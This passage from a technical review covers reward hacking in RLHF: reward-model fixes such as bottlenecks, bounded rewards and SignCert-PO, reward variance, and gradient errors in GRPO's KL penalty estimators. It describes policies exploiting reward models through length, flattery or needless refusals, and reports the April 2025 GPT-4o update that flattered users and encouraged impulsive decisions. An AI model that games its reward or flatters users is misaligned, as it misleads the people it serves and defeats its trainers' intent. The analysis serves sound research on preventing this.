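This is called an information bottleneck. If word choice barely helps to predict which response labellers prefer, the penalty for keeping it in z outweighs the improvement in prediction. The reward model therefore learns to discard it, and a policy can no longer earn reward by using unusual words. Miao and colleagues also found that overoptimised responses tended to be outliers among these codes, so such outliers could serve as a warning during training. The bottleneck protects less against policies that exploit length or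 flattery if labellers favoured those features, because they then help to predict the labels.

### Limiting how much a reward can pay

Another approach leaves the reward model alone and changes how its score enters training. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), Fu and colleagues argued for a reward that is bounded, rises quickly at first and then levels off. They proposed

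r̃ = σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a response from the reference policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, r̃ is the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference one.

The dull, good and bad responses have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 4. With the dull response as the reference, their shaped rewards are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.98. The differences are all smaller, so a fair comparison needs a smaller β. If β is lowered until the optimal policy favours the good response over the dull one as strongly as it did with the original rewards at β = 0.5, the policy writes the bad response 18% of the time instead of 91%. The expected true reward is 0.44 instead of −0.84. The bad response still has the highest shaped reward, so a small enough β would bring the problem back.

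As with clipped rewards, the narrow range also caps the KL of any policy that beats the reference on the full objective, at 20 nats when β = 0.05. But shaping also shrinks the differences between good responses. Two responses that score 4 and 5 points above the reference differ by only 0.011 after shaping, so training only weakly favors the better one.

Many reward functions add up several components, such as relevance and fluency, and increasing one component may stop improving the true result long before increasing the others does. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) estimated this point for each component, then constrained the component at that point using weights that adjust during training. The points depend on how the components are correlated, so a developer cannot find each one in isolation.

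Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, apply a similar constraint to features that they find inside a reward. They first reconstruct a reward from a trained policy, by teaching a network to tell its responses from those of the original model. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity into many features of which only a few are active at once, then splits the score into a sum of separate contributions. A feature counts as suspect if its contribution on known exploits is more than two standard deviations above normal. One of their four remedies maximises the clean part of the reward while keeping the average suspect part, H, below a limit c:

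λ ← max(0, λ + α · (H − c))

Here λ is the weight of the penalty on H and α is a step size. Like the 2019 controller for β, this rule can overshoot. Beigi and colleagues report that their features detect exploits with more than 90% precision and that the corrected models stay within 3% of their original capabilities. But the method needs examples of an exploit to find the features responsible, so it suits known faults such as excessive length or needless refusals.

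### Would a small change in the reward model flip the update?

An error in the reward model does the most harm when it flips the sign of a response's advantage, because the update then moves the response's probability in the wrong direction. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign.

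Most reward models end in a linear layer, r = w · h + b, where h holds the features of the response. If the advantage is the reward minus the group's average, then b cancels and

A = w · (h − h̄)

where h̄ is the average of h over the group. The smallest change in w that brings A to zero has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

A response has a small Δ if its score is close to the group's average or its features are far from the average. The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. For example, with ε = 0.1, a response with an advantage of 0.5 and features at a distance of 2 from the average has a Δ of 0.25 and keeps 60% of its advantage. If the distance were 10, Δ would be 0.05 and the advantage would become −0.5.

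The second response thus becomes less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. The same rule makes some responses with below-average scores more likely. Ono and colleagues allow this deliberately, choosing ε to reverse the sign for a fixed share of each batch. The share was 40% in their tests with different group sizes.

They trained policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, served as the basic method. BSPO, another competitor, adds a regularising term to the reward model's training. The table gives the percentage of responses that a separate gold reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to reference responses:

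| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Uncertainty-weighted ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

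SignCert-PO was best in three of these four settings but lost clearly to BSPO in the other, where it did no better than Dr. GRPO. In the last column, its lead over AdvPO is smaller than the variation between its own seeds, and several competitors' results come from a single seed. The ensemble did surprisingly badly. Its three members were each smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar, but larger members did not help on the Pythia summaries either.

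In the runs on Pythia summaries, Dr. GRPO's gold reward peaked at a KL of about 100 nats and then fell. SignCert-PO finished with a higher gold reward than that peak, at a much lower KL, so stopping Dr. GRPO at its peak would not have matched it. SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed under both methods with β = 0.001.

Ono and colleagues chose the settings of every method by its gold win rate, which a developer without a gold model could not do. SignCert-PO's advantage also shrank as the reward model was trained on more comparisons. Because Δ measures sensitivity to small changes in the last layer, it can be large for an error that the network has learned firmly, such as a large bonus for length. SignCert-PO can therefore miss such errors.

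### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Most of these repairs try to make the reward model's scores more correct or more cautious. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scores also need to be spread out across the responses that the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues call this spread under the current policy the reward variance. When it is low, the responses' advantages are close to zero and so is the gradient, which means that the objective is nearly flat around the policy. Benchmarks usually report accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, which ignores how far apart the scores are. For three equally likely responses, scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 give the same order as scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, but the second set gives a gradient 50 times smaller.

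Their first theorem says that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is the average over training prompts at the start of training. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this lower limit ten times longer. The result covers the true reward as well as the proxy. A small gradient alone would not prove it, because the gradient might grow quickly once training begins. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the policy can't escape the flat region quickly.

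The second theorem compares two reward models for the same policy. One ranks every pair correctly but gives almost equal scores to all the likely responses, and learning with it can take arbitrarily long. The other gets nearly every pair wrong but gives one good response a much higher score than the rest, and the policy quickly learns to write that response. A third theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the initial policy, since a model that gives different scores to one policy's responses may give equal scores to another's.

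The theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the last two also treat each response's probability as a separate parameter. A flat reward doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant fixes a uniformly compressed reward, but it doesn't help if the large differences are between responses that the policy never writes. GRPO's division by the standard deviation within each group is a more targeted remedy, but it also magnifies errors when the true differences are small.

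To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO and used a strong public reward model as the true reward. They made five reward models by varying the share of training prompts whose comparisons used the initial policy's own responses. The other comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by other models. They built a sixth by compressing the true reward without changing its ranking, and put all the scores on a common scale:

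| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on some proxies raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. These figures seem to come from only six reward models, one of which was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold elsewhere. The average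 of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy mattered more later in training. In long runs with a proxy, the true reward levelled off earlier and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also had a lower KL at the same true reward. In a test of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not show matching gains.

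These results also apply to bounded and pessimistic rewards. Any rule that brings the scores of likely responses closer together will slow learning, even if it removes errors. If β is fixed, such a rule also changes the optimal policy π⋆. For example, dividing every reward by 50 has the same effect on π⋆ as multiplying β by 50.

The first and third rows of the table help to explain why fresh comparisons are useful. A reward model trained only on other models' responses did better on the public data, 76.2% against 63.0%, but worse on the responses it would have to score during training. The fresh comparisons came from the initial policy, so they too would go out of date as training continued. Developers who can't pay for new labels at each stage can reweight the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives more weight to comparisons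 whose responses the current policy is likely to write. Reweighting should work best when the policy has changed little. At a KL of 10 nats, the policy's typical responses are about 22,000 times more likely than they were under the original model, and the dataset may contain nothing like them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

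The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI noted that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in weight toward the thumbs signal can make flattery much more likely. Suppose the main reward subtracts 1 point from a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 2, with weights of 1 − w and w. The total is 3w − 1, so the combined reward favors flattery once w exceeds one third. With β = 0.05, raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the honest one by about 400 under the optimal policy. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI's account does not give the weights.

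An ensemble trained on the same ratings would probably not have caught this, because all its members could correctly predict that users like agreeable answers. A cap on the thumbs component of the reward, like the constraints of Moskovitz and colleagues, could have limited that component's influence if OpenAI had known where to set the cap.

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and launched the update because the other results were positive.

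## 2024 to mid-2025: the KL estimate moves into the loss and its gradient proves wrong

Most work on reward models took the KL penalty for granted. In the same years, developers moved the penalty into the loss, where it no longer had the gradient they intended.

### GRPO takes the penalty out of the reward

The change came with GRPO. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions. For each question the policy wrote 64 answers, and a learned reward model scored them. (The reward model had learned from checks of whether answers were correct, not from human preferences.) Every token in an answer received that answer's group-relative advantage, A. GRPO then maximises an average over tokens of

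min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · k3

The k3 estimate is r − 1 − log r, where r is π_ref/π for the token that the policy sampled. GRPO makes the penalty a separate term in the loss, which the training software differentiates directly, instead of subtracting it from the reward. Later papers call this placement "KL in the loss".

Shao and colleagues moved the penalty into the loss to avoid complicating the advantage, which was a sensible aim. If all 64 answers to an easy question earn the same score, every advantage should be zero. But if the trainer first subtracts a KL penalty from each score, the penalties become the only source of differences within the group. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then scales those differences to a typical size of 1, however small β is.

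DeepSeekMath uses k3 because it is unbiased and never negative, and cites Schulman's note. Both properties concern the value of k3, not its gradient. Nothing in the paper's results suggested a problem. With β = 0.04, the trained model solved 88.2% of the problems in GSM8K and 51.7% of those in MATH, two standard test sets, and beat every open model in the paper's comparison.

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also used GRPO, and other developers copied the design. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found the same loss in the pseudocode or open-source code of several later papers, and suspected that it also affected the libraries TRL and Open Instruct. The intended penalty was still the reverse KL, which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes as the default in the original GRPO and in frameworks such as verl.

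Developers continued to choose between estimates by their values. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, rejected k1 because its negative samples might reward the model for "negative divergences". Early tests showed little difference between k2 and k3, so the paper used k2, which was simpler to compute and happens to be the only one of the three estimates with the right gradient.

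### The part that automatic differentiation leaves out

Let k(y) be an unbiased estimate of the KL from one sample y. The KL is then the average of k(y) over the policy's samples. The product rule gives one term for the change in k on each sample and one for the change in how often each sample appears:

∇KL = E[∇k(y)] + E[k(y) · ∇log π(y)]

Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients, treats the policy's sampled tokens as fixed, so it returns only the first term. Tang and Munos worked out how this omission affects each of the three estimates.

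For k1, the log-ratio log π − log π_ref, the gradient on one sample is ∇log π, since π_ref has no trainable parameters. This averages to zero, so the first term vanishes and the second is the whole gradient:

∇KL = E[log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π]

Subtracting k1 from the reward gives exactly this term, but differentiating k1 in the loss gives a term that averages to zero and does not depend on the reference policy. The penalty then only adds noise, and a larger β adds more of it.

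For k2, half the squared log-ratio, the chain rule gives log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π on each sample. This is the right gradient even though the value of k2 is biased, because the term that the software omits is exactly the gradient of that bias.

For k3, the gradient on one sample is (1 − r) · ∇log π. The 1 averages to zero. In the other part, π · r equals π_ref, so the average becomes

−Σ π_ref · ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref, π)

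This is the gradient of the forward KL, which Tang and Munos call "reverse". The regularisation comes entirely from r − 1, the control variate that Schulman added to reduce noise, so Tang and Munos call the effect incidental. If a trainer multiplies the control variate by λ, as Schulman's note allows, the KL estimate stays unbiased, but its gradient in the loss is also multiplied by λ.

In the two-token example from Schulman's estimates, the policy is (0.5, 0.5) and the reference is (0.9, 0.1). We differentiate with respect to the logit of token 1, the raw number the network outputs for that token before converting its outputs to probabilities. The score function ∇log π is 0.5 if the policy draws token 1 and −0.5 if it draws token 2.

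| Placement | If the policy draws token 1 | If it draws token 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (correct) | −0.294 | −0.805 | −0.549 |
| k1 in the loss | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | −0.294 | −0.805 | −0.549 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.400 | −0.400 | −0.400 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.106 | −0.405 | −0.149 |
| k3 in both | −0.294 | −0.805 | −0.549 |

The gradient is negative because the reference prefers token 1, so raising that token's logit lowers the KL. With k3 in the loss, the gradient is the same whichever token the policy draws. Someone comparing these gradients only by their noise would choose k3, but its gradient is 27% too small in magnitude.

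Using k3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient but loses the noise reduction. The reward term multiplies ∇log π by r − 1 − log r, and the loss term multiplies it by 1 − r. These multipliers add up to −log r, which is k1, so each sample gives the same gradient as putting k1 in the reward alone.

A developer would not see the mistake directly in the training curves. The logged value of k3 is still an unbiased estimate of the KL on fresh samples, even though its gradient is that of a different penalty. With k1 in the loss, the dashboard would show the correct KL, but the penalty would do nothing to limit it.

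### Where the wrong gradient is weak and where it explodes

The correct gradient and the gradient of k3 in the loss multiply the same score function by different numbers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compare the two multipliers:

| π/π_ref | Correct: log(π/π_ref) | k3 in the loss: 1 − π_ref/π |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
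| 0.9 | −0.105 | −0.111 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −9 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −99 |

While the policy stays close to the reference, the k3 penalty and the correct penalty nearly agree. As a response becomes much more likely than it was under the reference, the correct penalty keeps growing, but the weight of the k3 penalty never exceeds β. Liu and colleagues expect this to matter late in training, when the policy has moved towards its high-reward responses. The same problem affects responses that exploit the reward model, because they become common only by rising far above their reference probability.

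Conversely, k3 corrects too strongly on tokens that the policy has learned to avoid. For the earlier token with a probability of 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference, the multiplier is −499 instead of −6.2. With GRPO's β of 0.04, the penalty contributes −20 on that token, while advantages are typically around 1 in size. Such samples are rare, but a single one can dominate an update. Liu and colleagues note that the variance of 1 − r is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, which can be very large when their tails differ.

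### Forward KL and an overrated response

If the wrong gradient belonged to a penalty with the same optimum, the mistake would cost only speed. Both KLs are zero when the policy equals the reference, so with no reward they do share an optimum. A reward separates them. Tang and Munos give the policy that maximises the average reward minus β times the forward KL:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − reward(y))

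λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and it always exceeds the highest reward. They find it by a simple numerical search.

The earlier example of the dull, good and bad responses shows the effect this can have when the reward model is wrong. The reward model scores the bad response at 4 instead of −1, and the reference policy generates that response 1% of the time.

| β | Reverse KL: probability of the bad response | Reverse KL: true reward | Forward KL: probability of the bad response | Forward KL: true reward |
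|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 0.33 | 46% | −0.26 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.13 | 73% | −0.63 |
| 0.5 | 91% | −0.84 | 86% | −0.81 |

At β = 1, the wrong direction of KL raises the probability of the overrated response from 27% to 73%, and the true reward falls from 0.13 to −0.63. The resulting policy scores 0.24 on the intended objective, less than the reference policy's 0.34 without any training. The reward model's error and the gradient error compound each other. If the rewards were correct, the weaker penalty would not lead the policy toward a bad response.

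Raising β does not fully fix this. Under the forward KL, a β of about 2.8 brings the bad response back to 27%, but it also holds the good response at 27%, compared with 40% under the reverse KL at β = 1. The true reward is then about zero.

Under the reverse KL, the rarer a response is in the reference, the higher the reward it needs to become common, whereas under the forward KL, rarity hardly matters once the reward is high enough. If a very rare response scores g points above all the others and g is larger than β, the forward-KL optimum gives it a probability of about 1 − β/g. At β = 0.2, the one-in-a-million nonsense response from the beginning, which the reward model overrates by 2 points, has a probability of 2% under the reverse-KL optimum and 90% under the forward-KL optimum.

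But at β = 0.1 the order changes, with 99.8% for the reverse KL and 95% for the forward KL. The last row of the table shows the same crossover. The forward KL becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response the reference can produce, so the policy always keeps some probability on the ordinary responses. The forward KL therefore preserves variety better than the reverse KL, but protects less against a rare exploit at moderate β.

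These figures are only illustrative. They describe exact optima for three responses, each treated as a single action, whereas GRPO applies k3 to one token at a time, divides its rewards by their standard deviation, and usually stops long before reaching any optimum.

### A token's effect on later tokens

Even a correct gradient for each token can leave out part of the gradient for a whole response. Let ℓₜ be the log-ratio of the token at position t. An early token influences which tokens follow, and therefore how large the later log-ratios are. The full gradient includes this influence:

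∇KL(π, π_ref) = E[Σₜ (ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓ_T) · ∇log π(yₜ)]

Here T is the position of the last token. A loss that sums a separate penalty for each token keeps only ℓₜ in the bracket.

Suppose the policy and the reference both begin a response with A or B, at 50% each. After A they continue identically, and after B their continuations have a KL divergence of 2 nats. The total KL is 1 nat, and the policy could lower it by choosing B less often. The derivative of the total KL with respect to B's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. A token-level loss gives a gradient of zero for that first choice, because both models assign the same probabilities to the first token.

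The gradient of k3 at each position is that of a forward KL. For whole responses, a forward KL should average over texts from the reference policy, but the texts here are sampled from the policy being trained. Tang and Munos conclude that token-level k3 does not give even a partial gradient of any existing divergence between whole responses.

Their fix treats the response as one unit. For each of n sampled responses, the trainer computes

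(Σₜ ℓₜ − v) · Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ)

where the baseline v is the average total log-ratio of the other n − 1 responses. This is the leave-one-out idea from RLOO, applied to the KL. A second version reduces noise by pairing each token only with its own log-ratio and later ones, since the earlier ones contribute zero on average. For a response of 100 tokens, this cuts 10,000 products to 5,050. Tang and Munos note that useful baselines for this version are hard to compute.

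In code, the trainer multiplies log π(y) by the bracketed number and marks that number as a constant so the software doesn't differentiate it. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward already did this, so PPO and RLOO avoid both errors in principle, although PPO's handling of later tokens depends on its value network.

A trainer can also put k2 in the loss, but must square the sum of the tokens' log-ratios to get the full gradient. Summing k2 over tokens gives the correct gradient for the KL at each position but omits each token's effect on the KL at later positions.

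*The critical implementation detail of KL loss in GRPO*, an undated technical note by Zang, recommends computing the KL over the entire vocabulary whenever it goes in the loss. Differentiating the exact next-token KL does give −0.549 in the two-token example, because the formula includes every token's probability instead of relying on a sample. But this gradient still leaves out how the choice of token affects later ones.

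### Stale samples

All these results assume samples from the current policy, but GRPO's formula allows several updates per batch, and after the first update the samples come from an older policy. PPO's ratio ρ corrects the reward term for this mismatch. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO's KL term has no such factor and corrects it by replacing k3 with ρ · k3.

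In the two-token example, suppose the policy has moved from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) and the trainer is still using the old samples. The true gradient of the KL is now −0.130. The uncorrected losses give −0.213 for k3 and −0.289 for k2, so even k2 needs the factor. The k1 gradient is no longer zero but −0.300, though it doesn't depend on the reference. Minimising k1 on old samples lowers their probability, which pushes the policy away from the earlier version that generated them.

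The factor also matters on the very first update, when ρ equals 1. If the software differentiates ρ as well as k3, the product rule gives

∇(ρ · k3) = k3 · ∇log π + ∇k3

Automatic differentiation had left out the first term. Zhang and colleagues derived the factor to correct for stale samples, while Tang and Munos found the missing term by working out how to differentiate an average. For a single action, the same code change fixes both problems, but it still leaves out the effect on later tokens.

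Tang and Munos also mention that the squared log-ratio on whole responses leaves the optimal policy unchanged even when the samples come from another policy. At the intended optimum, the reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every response, so once the trainer subtracts the average, the gradient is zero regardless of which policy generated the samples. The path to the optimum can still differ from that of the true KL gradient, so Liu and colleagues ask for the correction with k2 as well.

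### Experiments from bandits to a 70-billion-parameter teacher

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on a bandit problem, a single choice among 100 options, which is small enough that they could calculate the exact gradient. They repeated each experiment 100 times and normally used four samples per update. As they increased the number of samples, the error of the correct gradient kept falling, while the errors of k1 and k3 in the loss levelled off because their gradients are biased.

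A further experiment used each gradient on its own to pull a policy towards a reference. The correct gradient reduced the KL. With k3 in the loss, the KL fell more slowly, and with k1 in the loss, it rose over time, probably because gradient noise made the parameters drift at random.

With a reward added, k3 in the loss did not bring the policy closer to the intended optimum, π⋆. Larger samples brought it closer to the forward-KL optimum instead. This is good evidence for the derivation, because the policy was moving steadily towards a different target rather than just failing to converge.

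The next test trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with a reward for matching the right answer. With β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced almost the same reward at each level of KL. k1 in the loss gave the highest KL for a given reward, as expected from a run with no working penalty. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the direction of the KL hardly mattered, and leave longer runs to future work.

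This result offers limited reassurance for RLHF. A program checked the answers, so the policy had no learned reward model to exploit, and the test could not measure whether the wrong gradient makes overoptimisation worse. The β of 0.001 also kept the penalty small, which limited the effect of any error in its gradient. Gao and colleagues measured KLs of tens of nats before their gold scores peaked, far outside the range where the two multipliers agree.

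Tang and Munos tested larger distances between the policy and the reference through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. An 8-billion-parameter model generated the answers, a 70-billion-parameter model served as the reference, and the KL was the entire objective. With token-level losses, the correct gradient lowered the KL over time, while k3 barely lowered it. The whole-response gradient did better than either, and both ways of reducing its noise helped further. The test isolates the gradient's effect well but exaggerates it for ordinary RLHF, where the policy starts out identical to the reference and the penalty is only one part of the objective.

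Liu and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with a learned policy and a reward for correct, well-formatted answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,300 mathematics problems, using each batch for a single update. They set β to 0.5, more than ten times the value in *DeepSeekMath*, which should make any difference between the penalties easier to see. Training with k1 in the loss looked nearly identical to training with no penalty. Both k2 and k3 limited how far the policy moved from the reference, but k2 kept it closer, with less variation in reward and response length.

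That supports the derivation but doesn't establish k2 as the better training choice. k2 pushes harder than k3 on any token that has become more likely, so the same β doesn't give equally strong penalties. A larger β with k3 might have kept the policy just as close to the reference policy. Comparing rewards at the same KL, as Tang and Munos did on MATH, avoids this problem.

Liu and colleagues claim to be the first to prove that k2 in the loss matches k1 in the reward, but Tang and Munos had published k2's gradient four months earlier. An undated web version of Liu and colleagues' work links to an earlier discussion on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and to a code change for the OpenRLHF library, so the order of discovery is unclear. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs, also used k2 in the loss.

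### A bug or a design choice

Tang and Munos call the differentiated k3 a "bug". Zhang and colleagues noticed at about the same time that k3 leads to the other direction of KL, but they treat the direction as one of several design choices. Their framework derives a correct loss for each direction, with the right weights for old samples. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also studies the forward KL as an objective.

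The KL gradient in GRPO as published is better described as a bug. *DeepSeekMath* states a penalty on KL(π, π_ref) and describes k3 as an estimate of it, but differentiating k3 gives the gradient of a different quantity. In slides from April 2026, Zhang and colleagues describe GRPO's gradient as a biased estimate for its intended off-policy objective. A developer also cannot justify token-level k3 as a deliberate forward KL between whole responses, because it averages over responses sampled from the policy rather than the reference model.

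The mathematics tests of Zhang and colleagues do not settle whether a properly implemented forward KL trains better models. The table gives each method's best accuracy at any point in training on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. "Differentiable" and "REINFORCE-style" are two ways of writing a loss with the same intended gradient, and DAPO is a later variant of GRPO without a KL penalty.

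| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.0% | 40.6% |
| DAPO | 57.4% | 47.4% |
| Forward KL, differentiable | 61.8% | 48.7% |
| Reverse KL, differentiable | 52.6% | 49.4% |
| Forward KL, REINFORCE-style | 59.6% | 50.3% |
| Reverse KL, REINFORCE-style | 57.8% | 52.1% |

The forward KL did better on the 2024 questions and the reverse KL on the 2025 questions, under both kinds of loss. Each year has only 30 questions, so a difference of 1.8 points is about half a question, even with scores averaged over 32 answers per question. Picking the best score during training also favours methods whose results fluctuate.

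The large gap to GRPO is weak evidence about the effect of the KL correction, because the new methods also used different clipping limits and a filter that removed questions the model nearly always or never solved. They also periodically reset the reference policy to the current one. Frequent resets keep the KL small, and the two KL directions are hardest to tell apart when it is small. Several later papers, including *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), compare the estimators in dedicated training runs.

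## Late 2025 to 2026: training runs that compare the estimators

Tang and Munos derived the gradient of each form of the penalty, but we cannot tell from their derivations how much a wrong gradient harms a real training run. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained language models with each combination of estimator (k1 or k3) and placement (in the reward or in the loss). They left out k2 because they wanted only estimators whose values are unbiased.

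The first experiment used a toy model that generates strings of zeros and ones, where the chance of a one depends on how many ones came before. The exact gradient of the KL is known for this model. Over 200 trials of 1,000 strings each, only k1 in the reward gave a gradient with little bias. The bias was largest for k3 in the reward.

### Four placements, two models

The main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training questions, with a program checking the final answers. They used RLOO with five responses per question, fresh samples for every update, and a β of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

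| Placement | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable, but less accurate than k1 in the reward |

The results for k1 in the loss are less consistent than they appear in the table. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. For Qwen, the paper's text lists β = 0.1 among the stable runs, but the caption of the matching figure lists 0.1 and 1 as unstable. Neither list includes 0.3, so one of the mentions of 0.1 may be a typo for 0.3.

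### How noise that averages to zero does harm

With k1 in the loss, a run should on average behave like one with no penalty, and the stable runs did. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra variance destabilised the others. We can estimate how much variance there is. If the trainer averages both terms over tokens in the same way, each token's update is

(A − β) · ∇log π

so k1 in the loss simply subtracts β from every advantage. It acts as a badly chosen baseline. Suppose β is 1 and all five responses to a question are correct. Their advantages should be zero, but each becomes −1, and the update makes all five correct answers less likely. Only the average over very many samples cancels this.

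When half the responses are correct, RLOO advantages with five responses have a variance of about 0.31. Subtracting β = 1 from each advantage multiplies the gradient noise by 4.2, if the size of ∇log π does not depend on whether the answer is correct. This noise moves the policy in random steps, and nothing pulls it back. The problem gets worse as the model improves, since the factor is 18 when 95% of responses are correct.

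This makes the failures at β = 1 easy to believe. It does not explain why Llama was stable at 0.1 but unstable at 0.05, where the added noise is below 5% in both cases. Some of these results were probably due to chance.

### Why k3 collapses in the reward and not in the loss

For a single choice of token, subtracting k3 from the reward has the same average gradient as penalising

KL(π, π_ref) − KL(π_ref, π)

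The trainer thus penalises the reverse KL but rewards the forward KL, which grows without limit as the policy abandons a token that the reference uses. Take the earlier two-token reference, (0.9, 0.1):

| Policy's probability of token 1 | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Reverse minus forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.368 | 0.143 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.071 | 0.144 | −0.073 |
| 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.367 | −0.267 |

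The penalty keeps falling after the policy has passed the reference, and it is lowest when the policy never writes token 2. Even with no reward, a little noise is enough to move the policy past 0.9, and the penalty then pushes it towards writing token 1 every time. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapses more generally to high bias and variance.

With k3 in the loss, the average gradient for each token's logit is π − π_ref. It lies between −1 and 1, vanishes at the reference and always pushes the policy back towards it. This is the wrong penalty, but it still restrains the policy, which makes stable training less surprising. Shah and colleagues also warn that updates which are not the gradient of any objective may never converge. For whole responses, token-level k3 in the loss produces such updates, so that warning alone does not distinguish the stable placements from the unstable ones.

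### What the correct gradient gained

The two stable placements did not give equally good models. Shah and colleagues tested them on two sets of mathematics problems and, as out-of-domain tests, on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by these relative margins:

| Model | Mathematics | College science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
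| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These gains are relative, so a gain of 19.06% would raise an accuracy of 40% to 47.6%. Qwen gained more outside mathematics, while Llama gained more within it, so the runs do not support a general claim that the correct gradient mostly helps on unfamiliar tasks.

The better evidence that the gradient matters comes from a smaller experiment in the appendix. Qwen trained for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct for either estimate. Both versions performed about as well as k1 in the reward, and all three beat k3 in the loss. With the same estimate and only the gradient changed, k3 collapsed when it was only in the reward, did moderately well when it was only in the loss, and did well when it was in both.

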